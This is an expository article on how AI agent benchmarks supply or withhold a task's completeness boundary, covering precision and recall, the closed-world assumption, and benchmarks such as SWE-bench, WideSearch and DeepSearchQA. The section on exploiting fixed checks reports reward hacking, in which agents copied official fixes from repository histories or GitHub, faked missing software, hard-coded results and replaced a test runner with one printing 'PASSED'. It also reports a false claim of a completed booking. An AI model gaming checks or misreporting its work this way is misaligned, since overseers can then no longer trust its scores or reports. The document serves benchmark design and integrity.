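# Closed-world and open-world evaluation of AI agents

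## What does it mean for a task's boundary to be known or unknown?

A closed-world task comes with a statement of what counts as finished, such as booking a particular flight or making a given set of tests pass. An open-world task has no such statement. For example, a request for every complaint that customers have ever published about a product doesn't specify how many complaints there are, so the agent has to work that out during the task. The terms come from database theory, but "open-world" has since gained other meanings in AI research.

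In this literature, an agent is a large language model together with software that lets the model act. *Work Agents*, a survey of such systems by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), calls this software a harness. The harness assembles the text the model reads, carries out the actions the model proposes, and feeds the results back, repeating these steps until the work ends. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

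The same guide defines some useful terms for these tests. A task is a single test with "defined inputs and success criteria". A grader, which can be a program, another language model or a human expert, scores the attempt. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks scored in a common way so that people can compare agents. It is best for a grader to check the outcome itself rather than rely on the agent's account of it. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

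### The completeness criterion

Anthropic's definition of a task assumes that the success criteria are given. In *Forage V2*, the independent researcher Huaqing Xie (2026) defines an open-world task as one given to the agent without its completion boundary. The agent gets a specification, such as "collect all products in this category", and must both discover the completeness criterion and produce an output that satisfies it. In a closed-world task, the criterion comes with the request.

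A task's boundary, also called its completeness criterion, has two parts. The denominator is the number of items to find or do, and the quality standard is what each item must meet to count. In one of Xie's examples, the agent must prove a theorem and verify all the edge cases. The denominator is the number of edge cases, and the standard is whatever a mathematician would accept as a proof.

An agent can know one part of the boundary and not the other. A translator given twelve chapters knows exactly how much there is to translate but may have little idea how polished the client wants the prose. For research reports, both parts tend to be vague. A market scan, a check on a company before an acquisition and a scientific report each call for a different level of thoroughness, according to Anthropic's guide, and experts may disagree about whether a given report is comprehensive.

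A small invented case illustrates the standard measures of completeness. A county asks an agent to list every bridge that closed for repairs last year, and the agent returns ten bridges. A clerk has the answer key, the reference list that the grader compares with the agent's result. The key lists twenty bridges, including eight of the agent's ten.

Precision is the share of the returned items that are correct, here 8/10, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the items in the key that the agent returned, here 8/20, or 0.40. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

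F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / 1.20 ≈ 0.53

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two, so padding a list with wrong answers lowers the score. If the county has 300 bridges and the agent lists them all, its recall is perfect, but its precision drops to 0.07 and its F1 to 0.125. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and others in which agents must compile complete lists from the web, ranks agents by F1 partly for this reason.

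Coverage is a looser measure. It is the number of items found divided by whatever denominator is in use, which may be only an estimate, possibly the agent's own. If the agent estimates that ten bridges closed last year and finds ten, it will report 100 percent coverage, even though its recall against the clerk's key is 40 percent. Xie observed this pattern in experiments with a system called Forage and named it denominator blindness.

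Without the clerk's key, recall cannot be computed. Someone can still check the ten bridges that the agent returned, but Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, show that when an assessor judges only the items that agents pass on, the verdicts establish precision and only a lower bound on recall. In the county, the assessor confirms eight bridges and never looks at the other 290. Recall could be anywhere from under 3 percent (8/298), if all 290 closed, to 100 percent, if none did, and rechecking the ten bridges would not narrow that range.

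### Who knows the criterion, and when

What matters for an evaluation is who has the criterion when the work begins.

| Who knows the criterion at the start | Example | What a grader can compute |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the grader | Send a particular text message from a phone. In the version that Xu and colleagues describe, the task is complete once the phone's message database contains the message. | Pass or fail |
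| The grader only | From Gupta and colleagues: list every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85 percent, on World Bank data for 2023. | Precision, recall and F1 against the key |
| Nobody | From Xie: find all the proteins associated with a disease. | Precision on the items that someone checks; coverage against an estimate |

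Xie seems too quick to class all benchmarks, unit tests and competitions as closed-world. The benchmark *DeepSearchQA* has 900 prompts, each with a verified set of answers that the agent never sees. Gupta and colleagues built it in part to test whether agents can tell when a search is complete without any signal that it is. The agent doesn't know the denominator, so these tasks are open-world by Xie's definition, even though they have an answer key.

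They are fairly mild ones, though. The World Bank prompt states the rule for membership and names the source. An agent that checks the World Bank's figures country by country will find both the items and their total number, and it can confirm that its list is complete. Gupta and colleagues also tied every prompt to a date or to a source that does not change, so the correct answer stays the same. The protein example has no such guarantee, because biologists may not yet have discovered some of the links that the agent is supposed to list.

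Benchmarks ordinarily hide the answer key from the agent. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a method for building agent benchmarks, explicitly requires this. The agent gets the prompt and a prepared environment, while only the evaluator has the reference answers, scoring scripts and checklists. Scoring rubrics and hidden constraints must also stay out of the prompt. Anthropic's guide, by contrast, advises that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, because otherwise agents fail over vague instructions. Both approaches keep the answers secret, but they disagree about whether to tell the agent the quality standard. A benchmark that withholds the standard also tests whether the agent can work out what a good result would look like.

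Sometimes the grader's answer key is incomplete. For one set of search tasks, *Table-as-Search* (2026) describes a complete reference list as computationally infeasible. The researchers instead pooled verified correct answers from commercial systems, their own systems and human experts, had domain experts check the combined list, and left it open to additions. Such a key contains only the answers that people and programs have found so far.

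Every scored test needs a criterion, but an evaluation can have one and still be open. At an egg hunt, the parent who hid twenty eggs can score the children, even though the children don't know when to stop looking. When people pick mushrooms, nobody knows how many are in the wood, but a judge can still throw out the poisonous ones and say which of two pickers did better.

The distinction concerns who knows the criterion and when they learn it. Gupta and colleagues had their answer sets before any agent started. *Table-as-Search* built its key from the searches themselves. In Forage, a separate evaluator agent revises its estimate of the denominator during the work. Part of the distinction survives the objection, however. When nobody has the full list, a score compares the agent with what somebody currently knows and does not measure the share of everything that exists.

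### The closed-world assumption

The vocabulary goes back to a paper that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter presented at a 1977 workshop on logic and databases in Toulouse and published as a book chapter the next year. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) asks how a program should treat facts that its database leaves out. An airline's database lists flights and the cities they connect, so a reader who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect them. This inference relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement the database can't prove as false. Under the open-world assumption, a statement is unknown unless the records prove it true or false.

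Reiter's example has four teachers, *a* to *d*, and three students, *A* to *C*. The records show that *a* teaches *A* and *B*, *b* teaches *B*, and *c* teaches *C*. If we ask who does not teach *B*, the common-sense answer is *c* and *d*, which is also the answer under the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is the empty set, because the records don't rule out that *c* or *d* teaches *B*.

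Without the assumption, someone would have to record every negative fact too to get the sensible answer. This toy school has eight negative facts and four positive ones, and the imbalance is far greater in a real database. The assumption avoids that work, but only under a condition that Reiter stated as "There are no gaps in our knowledge." If the school didn't know whether *a* teaches *C*, it could not treat the missing entry as a no.

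When information is missing, the closed-world assumption can even lead to a contradiction. Suppose a database contains only the statement that either *P* or *Q* is true. It proves neither one, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the statement. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in Horn databases, a large and useful class whose clauses never contain an "either-or" of this kind.

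The same empty search result can mean different things to an agent, depending on whether the data it searched is complete. *Discoverable Agent Knowledge* (Payne, Tamma and Daga, 2026) gives a medical example in which an agent checks whether two drugs are dangerous in combination and finds no record. If the table of dangerous combinations is complete, the agent may conclude that there is no known danger of this kind. If nobody has declared the table complete, the agent knows only that the table doesn't list the pair, so it has no basis for a plan that relies on the pair being safe. The locally closed-world assumption is a middle position, in which a database's publisher declares some kinds of record complete and leaves the rest open. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether language models follow such declarations.

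The same ambiguity comes up whenever an agent's searches stop finding anything new. Gupta and colleagues describe it as the difference between "I have not found it yet" and "It does not exist". An agent that declares a job complete for that reason is making a closed-world assumption about its own notes. This assumption is sometimes justified, as with the World Bank's table, which has a last row. On the open web it usually isn't, and one late discovery can undo the conclusion. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* calls this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, meaning that adding a fact can remove a conclusion that used to follow.

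Graders also assume that the answer key is complete, often without saying so, when they mark an answer wrong because it isn't in the key. *QO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on finding events in a collection of 22,984 articles, shows how this assumption can fail. Checking every article for all eight types of event was infeasible, so the researchers judged 1,376 of 16,414 candidate events and added to the key the 614 on which all three judgments agreed. For one question about 2013, the key names two companies. One tested system also returned a third, Trimble, which did complete acquisitions that year, according to articles in the collection. A strict comparison with the key would count Trimble as an error. *QO-Bench* therefore classes such answers as unjudged rather than wrong, and treats its precision figures as lower bounds.

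In the county bridge example, suppose the clerk later discovers five closures that were missing from the key, including the agent's two supposed mistakes. Precision rises from 0.80 to 1.00 even though the agent's list hasn't changed. Recall is now 10/25, which is still 0.40.

### Two meanings of "open-world"

The closed-world assumption passed from databases into robot planning, where "open" took on a different meaning. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling*, call a world open when the robot may meet situations that its planner did not foresee. In their example, a robot goes to fetch a cup for drinking water and finds a fork, a knife and a spoon in it. The robot's goal is clear, but its planner did not foresee the obstacle. Bowen Xu, in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, draws the line differently, separating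 partially open from fully open worlds, and argues that testing intelligence, as opposed to particular skills, requires a fully open one.

Xie's idea is similar to what Xu and colleagues call work openness, the extent to which an agent has to discover the relevant files, tools, rules and people for itself. But a task can have high work openness and still have a known boundary. For example, an agent answering a question from GAIA, a benchmark of web research questions, may have to search many sites, but it knows from the start that it is looking for a single answer.

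The other current use of "open-world" describes a way of testing agents. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, apply it to long, messy, real-world trials that people judge mainly by reading what the agent did. They look at five features:

- whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms;
- whether the task would take a person days or weeks;
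- whether there are few enough tasks to examine each one closely;
- whether humans may step in when the agent hits an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test;
- whether the verdict rests on a close reading of the agent's logs more than on an average score.

No single feature determines whether an evaluation is open-world. Kapoor and colleagues include a project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, even though it ran in a sandbox without access to live services. Their own project, CRUX, began with an agent that had to publish an iPhone app.

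An evaluation can be open-world in this sense even when its task is not. The compiler had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, a demanding but explicit goal. *DeepSearchQA* is the reverse, since its agents don't know how many items a complete answer contains, but a formula determines their scores. The two senses often occur together because open-ended tasks usually lack a simple pass/fail criterion, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, and expert reading is then one of the few ways to judge the result. From here on, an "open-world task" is one whose completeness criterion the agent must discover, whether or not a grader holds an answer key. An "open-world evaluation" is a long real-world trial of the kind Kapoor and colleagues describe, whatever its task.

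## Why do most agent benchmarks supply the boundary?

Most agent benchmarks supply the boundary because a program has to grade the result, and nobody can write that program without first deciding what counts as finished. Benchmark builders then put much of that decision into the instructions, so that agents don't fail over requirements they couldn't have known. This makes a benchmark cheap to run, easy to repeat and useful for training, but it also makes the score weak evidence of whether an agent can find a boundary for itself.

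### How a benchmark is built

Building an agent benchmark takes roughly five steps: choosing the tasks, removing ambiguity, fixing the starting state, writing an automatic check, and confirming that someone can solve each task. OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, went through all five. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *OSWorld* that the work took nine computer science students about 1,800 hours in total, or almost five hours per task.

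The students collected tasks from forums, tutorials and how-to videos, and two of them checked each one for feasibility and ambiguity. They then wrote a file that sets up a simulated computer the same way every time, with the right documents downloaded and the right windows open. A script extracts something from the computer's final state, such as a saved spreadsheet, and compares it with what should be there. Two people who had not prepared the task then tried to do it and reported unclear instructions, as well as scripts that passed wrong results or failed correct ones.

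Writing the script that checks a task fixes the task's boundary. Until then, the task could still be as open-ended as "make this spreadsheet presentable". Afterwards, it is finished when the script returns a pass, whatever the person who asked had in mind. The work of removing ambiguity from the task description determines how much of this criterion the agent learns in advance.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, from fixes that already came with tests. They began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 open-source Python projects. They kept the changes that a project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also altered the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without each fix and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The boundary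 of each task therefore comes from tests that a programmer wrote for one particular fix, without a benchmark in mind, and this later caused problems.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a sound benchmark. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test, and the check should pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter version for code, in which every solution that satisfies the instruction must pass and every other must fail.

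This definition nearly rules out open-world tasks. If the instruction doesn't determine how much there is to do, people can disagree about which solutions satisfy it, and then no check can meet the definition. Benchmarks can avoid this with instructions that determine the full answer without revealing its size, as the prompts in *DeepSearchQA* do.

### Code repair against hidden tests

SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026, has 642 software tasks. The agent gets the project as it was before the fix, a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions and classes it must create. It doesn't see the tests. Some of them fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, and the others already pass and must keep passing.

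The requirements can be very detailed. The first version of *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from Open Library, a website that catalogues books. The task in the problem description is to add Google Books as a backup source of book data. The requirements name the function to write and list ten data fields it must handle. They also require the program to log a warning and skip a book if Google Books returns more than one match for it.

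Deng and colleagues also tried leaving out the requirements and the function names. The share of tasks that GPT-5 solved fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent. The researchers blame the tests, which accept only a narrow set of solutions. With fewer instructions, agents can write more varied code, and the tests may reject it even when it works. The drop therefore may not show how badly agents do when they have to find the boundary themselves.

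Similar problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had already screened. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one model did not consistently solve. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

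Even a very good engineer would have no particular reason to choose that function name. The two extra bugs are less clear-cut, since someone who examined the whole function might find them. OpenAI's reviewers made a similar distinction when they later audited SWE-Bench Pro, separating ambiguity that an agent can resolve by studying the nearby code from requirements that it cannot reasonably infer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the company's earlier advice to use it.

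Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, 141 of them mainly because the tests required something that the instruction never stated. They required each instruction to state any new behavior that a hidden test checks, though not how to program it. When they changed an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix had to solve the task from the new text alone.

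This leaves an agent with plenty of technical work but little of the boundary to discover. It has to find where in the code the change belongs, decide how to write it, and work out which existing features it might break. Only the last of these concerns what counts as finished, and the agent can usually check it by running the project's existing tests. Dan and colleagues treat an unstated requirement as a defect, which is reasonable if the aim is to grade programming fairly, but in an open-world task, finding that requirement would be part of the agent's job.

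### Final states and short answers

In OSWorld, the agent gets one instruction and a view of the screen, and controls the mouse and keyboard. A typical check is whether the browser still holds any Amazon cookies after the agent is asked to delete them. The word "open-ended" in the benchmark's subtitle refers to the range of software the tasks can involve, and each task still has a check that defines success.

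The agent has to discover one thing about the boundary, which is whether the task is possible. Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, often because a user asked for a feature that the software doesn't have. An agent ends its work by declaring the task done or infeasible, and for these thirty the correct answer is "infeasible".

WebArena has 812 tasks on simulated websites. The agent gets an instruction, and the grader checks either the state of the site afterwards or the text of the agent's answer. Zhu and colleagues found that faults in how WebArena matches text inflate agents' scores by 5.2 percent. They also warn that, in general, if a check only looks for the right answer somewhere in the response, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. Such a check rewards recall and ignores precision, so returning all 300 of the county's bridges would also pass.

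GAIA and BrowseComp use questions with one short answer. GAIA's 466 questions involve web searches and reasoning, and the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one. In BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, the agent has to identify something from several obscure clues, and the answer is hard to find but easy to verify.

When a question has only one correct answer, the agent can test each candidate against the clues and has a good reason to stop once one fits them all. An agent listing every bridge closure has no equivalent signal, because it can confirm that an item is correct without knowing whether there are more.

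### Why a final-state check needs a controlled environment

Checking a final state is meaningful only if the agent alone could have produced that state. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains this with one of the 507 business tasks in its benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench. A customer asks a travel company's agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. A grader that read only the conversation might pass this run.

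After the agent finishes, ThinkingBox-Bench compares the company's records with the records that should exist. The booking starts with no special requests, and the support ticket starts open. To pass, the agent must add the request for a quiet room away from elevators and ice machines to the booking, and mark the ticket as solved with the correct resolution. The order of steps does not matter, so the agent can look up the ticket first or retry a failed search and still pass.

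For the comparison to work, Microsoft has to control four things:

- The records start in a known state.
- The agent can change them only through the tools that the task provides.
- A second language model plays the customer and gives the booking reference and room preference only when the agent asks.
- Every attempt gets a fresh copy of the records.

If attempts shared one database, a second agent could pass by doing nothing after the first had added the request and closed the ticket. If a hotel clerk could also edit the bookings, a correct record would not prove that the agent had made it. The benchmark also compares the database as a whole, so an agent that adds the request but alters an unrelated record should fail.

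This degree of control is hard to achieve on the live internet. Some OSWorld tasks ask for figures that change, such as how often other researchers have cited a paper, and the script fetches these during grading. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on websites that change at all and recommend freezing the environment when the benchmark comes out.

The quiet-room task does leave part of the boundary for the agent to work out. To pass, the agent must deal with the support ticket and warn that the hotel can't guarantee the room, but the customer's opening message mentions neither. The agent can presumably learn of both requirements by carefully reading the company policies that come with the task.

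A benchmark that controls its records can still check for a badly chosen end state. τ-bench, an earlier customer-service benchmark, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the correct final state is the same as the starting state. Zhu and colleagues found that a program returning empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

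### What builders gain

Automatic grading saves a great deal of work. Once written, OSWorld's scripts can grade any number of agents. For code, even the tasks can be built automatically. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a system that turned 269 of 671 reported software issues into valid tasks, at an average cost of $0.045 each. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than two dollars per run. By comparison, the single trial in which an agent published an iPhone app cost about $1,000.

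Automatic grading also makes it possible to run each task many times. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of its 507 tasks, more than 120,000 runs, far too many for people to read. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 65 percent of the time. It succeeded at least once on 91 percent of the tasks but passed all 20 attempts on only 25 percent. A single trial per task can't show that gap, which a company would want to know about before letting an agent handle bookings unsupervised.

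A shared criterion lets people compare models as long as they also use the same harness, but often they don't. Only two of the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had previously been used to test four or more of the listed models with the same harness. The choice of harness can affect scores. Dan and colleagues ran three models with three harnesses each, and the gap between a model's best and worst harness ranged from 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points.

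The same automatic checks can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a reward more likely. In their work on open-world evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues argue that "whatever is precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for". They point out that leading evaluation platforms such as Harbor double as training platforms. Dan and colleagues used Harbor for SWE-Bench Pro V2.

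Developers can train agents on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's, even if they never train on the benchmark itself. This gives them a reason to keep producing tasks with a known boundary, and probably makes scores on such tasks rise faster than ability on work that nobody can check automatically.

### How agents exploit a fixed check

A model that passes a check by taking a shortcut still gets the reward. At the AI company Poolside, one model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20 percent over a weekend of training, to about 64 percent, without a similar jump on other benchmarks. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin traced the rise to the project histories stored with the tasks. The histories included the later change that fixed each bug, and the model had learned to look it up.

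*Maco-RL* (2026) reports the same behavior in both training and evaluation runs. On one task the model used a standard command to display the official fix and then edited the code to match. On others it copied the missing function from a leftover copy of the finished program. The researchers then removed the histories and the leftover copies.

Agents can also find answers on the public web. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the official solution word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that a Claude model had retrieved the known fix in most of its successes on the same benchmark, and that scores fell sharply once the answers were inaccessible. Jain works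 for Cursor, which sells a competing model, but the same study found an even larger drop for Cursor's own model.

Blocking the internet doesn't prevent every false pass. When agents couldn't download software they needed, some made a fake version of it. Dan and colleagues saw this in several runs. These runs passed in the agent's own workspace but failed when the researchers applied the agent's code changes to a clean copy of the project. They also showed that an agent could pass without touching the project's code, by replacing the program that runs the tests with one that prints "PASSED".

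Evaluators can find most of these shortcuts only by reading the logs. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search agents' logs, then checked a sample by hand. On a benchmark of web research questions, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, agents had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, cites a related finding by the company Scale AI that blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks reduced performance by about 15 percent.

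Supplying the boundary does not cause all of these problems. Answers can leak from any benchmark that stores them, even if it hides the number of items from the agent. Hard-coding the expected result is more closely tied to a fixed check, because the agent must be able to predict what will be checked.

### What near-perfect scores show

Scores on the SWE-bench family have risen quickly. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, although some of those passes may have been copied. On the repaired version, with the internet blocked, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9 percent. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 tasks that several model families had tended to fail, and Opus 5 solves 98 percent of them.

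These results are strong evidence that the best agents can make a substantial change to a large program when someone has stated what the change must do, but they don't show whether the agents could have worked out the requirements themselves. One repaired task requires a list of the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires "Sample", but the original instruction led agents to return "Sample.app". No agent had solved this task before Dan and colleagues stated the rule in the instruction. Afterwards, all five systems they compared solved it.

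The earlier failures don't show that the agents were bad at discovering requirements, because the instruction had pointed them to a different answer, and the later successes don't show that they are good at it. Even when an agent meets an unstated requirement, it may be remembering the answer. OpenAI describes a task from Django, a web-programming toolkit, whose tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the option from a later version of Django.

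The scores also provide little evidence about whether agents stop too early. Dan and colleagues found that for three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the typical failed run was 1.6 to 2 times as long as the typical successful one. These agents mostly failed while still trying to make the code work. An agent that finds ten bridges and reports a complete list fails by stopping too early, and a benchmark that states the requirements in advance gives agents few chances to fail this way.

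## What happens when the grader has the full list and the agent does not?

In some benchmarks, an agent must find every item that meets a condition, but only the grader has the full list. In 2025, the strongest systems found a little over half of the required facts on one such benchmark and almost never returned a perfect table. By spring 2026, the best agents gave exactly the right answer to about 85 percent of the prompts on another.

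### How WideSearch tests for complete lists

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a ByteDance benchmark of 200 tasks that need a lot of searching but little difficult reasoning. Half are in English and half in Chinese. In one, a student wants the minimum grades for master's programs in civil engineering at the Ivy League universities and at Australia's Group of Eight. In another, someone wants every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025. The agent searches the live web and fills in a table whose columns the prompt specifies.

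The agent has to work out which rows belong in the table and then find what goes in each cell. Working out the rows is sometimes easy. The eight Ivy League universities and the eight Australian ones are easy to look up, so the student's table has 16 rows. The concert table has 533, but the agent can't tell that from the prompt.

Annotators took real user queries and rewrote the vague ones. For each query, an annotator searched the web exhaustively and compiled a reference table to serve as the answer key. The researchers then dropped any task that a language model could complete from memory, or that took a person less than ten minutes or fewer than ten web pages. They ran a commercial system on each remaining task and had both their grading program and human experts score its answer. If the two scores agreed less than 95 percent, they revised the task or its key. Most of the final tables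 contain between 100 and 1,000 facts, and nine contain more than 5,000.

WideSearch has three main metrics:

- **Success rate** is the share of tables that match the key perfectly.
- **Row-level F1** treats each complete row as one item.
- **Item-level F1** treats each cell as one item.

If an agent lists a concert with the wrong venue, the row is wrong, but the other four cells still count towards item-level F1.

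A team of agents running on OpenAI's o3 model had the best success rate in 2025, at 5.1 percent. One agent divided up the work and the others searched in parallel. Each task ran four times, so the team produced about 41 perfect tables in 800 attempts. Its item-level F1 was 57.3 percent and its row-level F1 was 37.8 percent. These models date from mid-2025, so the scores don't show how well current agents perform.

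People found the tasks hard too. Ten volunteers did two tasks each, with any tools they liked and no time limit. They got four of the twenty tables exactly right, or 20 percent, which is a rough figure given so few tables. Their item-level F1 was 82.4 percent, well above any agent's average. Wong and colleagues say that several people checking one another's work can reach nearly 100 percent, but the answer key was made by the same kind of cross-checking, so some of that agreement is to be expected.

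Recall was lower than precision for every system. For the o3 team, 67.2 percent of the cells it returned were correct, but it found only 54.5 percent of the cells in the key. Part of the reason may be that the agents did little searching. In a separate study of 100 of the tasks, people consulted 44 web pages per task on average and took about two hours and twenty minutes. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, made about eight searches and opened between three and four pages. The o3 team made 27 searches and opened 16 pages. Dividing the work among several agents raised item-level F1 for all seven models tested this way.

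Repeated attempts also helped, but the gain is hard to use in practice. Wong and colleagues gave the model Kimi K2 up to 128 attempts at each task and kept the best score. Its item-level F1 rose to nearly 80 percent, while the share of tasks with at least one perfect table stayed below 20 percent. Picking the best table requires the answer key, and a user without it would have no sure way to tell which of the 128 tables was the most complete.

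### What the 5.1 percent measures

In *Forage V2*, Xie wrongly cites WideSearch as evidence that agents "achieve only 5.1% actual coverage while self-reporting high confidence". The 5.1 percent is the share of tables without a single error, and the system that achieved it covered 54.5 percent of the cells. WideSearch also didn't measure the agents' confidence, and in one of its examples the agent says that it can't provide the list. Agents may well overestimate how complete their answers are, but that claim needs other evidence.

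The concert table shows how far apart coverage and perfection can be. Suppose an agent gets each row right with probability *p*, and errors in different rows are independent. The chance that all 533 rows are right is *p* multiplied by itself 533 times:

- If *p* = 0.99, the chance is 0.99^533 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5 percent.
- If *p* = 0.999, the chance is 0.999^533 ≈ 0.59, or about 59 percent.

An agent that is 99 percent accurate on each row makes about five errors in the table and almost never completes it perfectly. The same agent would complete the student's 16-row table perfectly about 85 percent of the time. A success rate therefore depends heavily on how long the tables are.

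The success rate also gives very different failures the same score. Suppose one agent finds all 533 concerts but gets five venues wrong, while another overlooks a leg of a tour and returns 400 rows, all correct. Both score zero, although only the second agent misjudged how much there was to find. Row-level F1 distinguishes them, at 0.99 for the first and 0.86 for the second.

The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic, because errors tend to cluster. If an agent has the wrong name for an arena, it will get every concert there wrong. Suppose the rows fail in blocks of ten, with the same 99 percent accuracy overall. The agent then has only about 53 chances to go wrong, and the probability of a perfect table rises from 0.5 percent to about 59 percent.

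A benchmark for legal work shows the same clustering in practice. In its May 2026 system card, which describes tests of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model met 89 percent of the grading criteria on average and all of them on 9.6 percent of tasks. A typical task has 56 criteria. If the model had an independent 89 percent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 56 about 0.15 percent of the time. Even on the shortest task, with 23 criteria, it would meet them all only about 7 percent of the time. The model's failures must therefore have been concentrated in some tasks or some kinds of criteria.

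A strict success rate also magnifies the grader's mistakes. In WideSearch, a language model judges whether a city or venue matches the key, and its judgments agree with human experts' about 98 percent of the time. The concert table has 1,066 such cells. If the model had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of rejecting each correct cell, a flawless table would pass only about a third of the time.

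However, small errors don't explain most of the failures in 2025. Row-level F1 was below 40 percent, so the typical table was far from perfect. The calculation applies better to the volunteers, who got most cells right but still failed on most tables.

### Separating missing items from wrong details

Row-level F1 still counts a row with one wrong cell as a failure, just like a missing row. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added column F1, which comes closer to measuring only whether the agent found the right set of rows. It compares only the columns that identify each row, such as the date of a concert, so a missing concert lowers the score but a wrong venue doesn't.

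Their benchmark, from the Chinese company Alibaba, combines long lists with puzzles. For 135 of its 220 questions, the researchers took a WideSearch task and replaced the name of its subject with clues. For the other 85, they took an existing puzzle and asked for a table about its answer. One puzzle describes a Chinese athlete without naming him. The agent must identify him as the badminton player Lin Dan and then list his competition results from 2010 to 2020.

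The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, produced a perfect table 2.39 percent of the time. Its column F1 was 42 percent, so it often had the wrong set of rows, apart from any errors in the details. On the questions adapted from WideSearch, the models and agents that Lan and colleagues compared identified the hidden subject 89 percent of the time but did much worse at assembling the list, with an average column F1 of 46 percent.

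The agents may have done poorly for reasons other than misjudging how long the lists were. In about a quarter of cases, the agent's searches produced more text than the model could handle at once. Some agents hit an error, concluded that the task was impossible and returned an empty table. Surprisingly, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answering from memory with no search tools, had a column F1 of 45 percent, higher than any of the agents. Many of these lists must have been at least partly in its training data, and searching badly could produce worse answers than not searching.

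Most of the failures that Wong and colleagues describe in detail also have little to do with the boundary. One agent found the right universities but never looked up their application deadlines, although the prompt asked for them. Another credited Harvard with an entry requirement from the University of Houston. A third invented a $15 entrance fee for a national park when its search found nothing. The agent that admitted defeat was asked to report economic growth for each country in sub-Saharan Africa, and it gave up after one broad search returned figures for the region as a whole. The list of countries was easy to find, so the agent failed because it didn't persist, not because it didn't know what to look for.

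### Stopping early and padding the list

*DeepSearchQA*, which appeared in January 2026, separates two ways an agent can get a list wrong. It can stop early and miss items, which Gupta and colleagues call under-retrieval, or it can find everything and then add items that don't belong, which they call over-retrieval. An agent that is unsure whether its list is complete may add extra items to avoid missing any.

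The benchmark sorts every response into one of four classes. For a question like "List the planets in the Solar System", they work like this:

| Class | What the agent returned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Exactly the items in the key | The eight planets |
| Partially correct | Some of the items but not all, with or without wrong ones | Seven of the planets |
| Correct with extraneous answers | Every item in the key, plus at least one wrong one | The eight planets and Pluto |
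| Fully incorrect | No item in the key | Only moons |

F1 alone barely distinguishes leaving out a correct item from adding a wrong one. For a list of the eight planets, leaving out one gives an F1 of 0.93, and adding Pluto gives 0.94. The practical consequences can be very different, because a user can check a padded list and delete the extras but can't tell from a short list what is missing.

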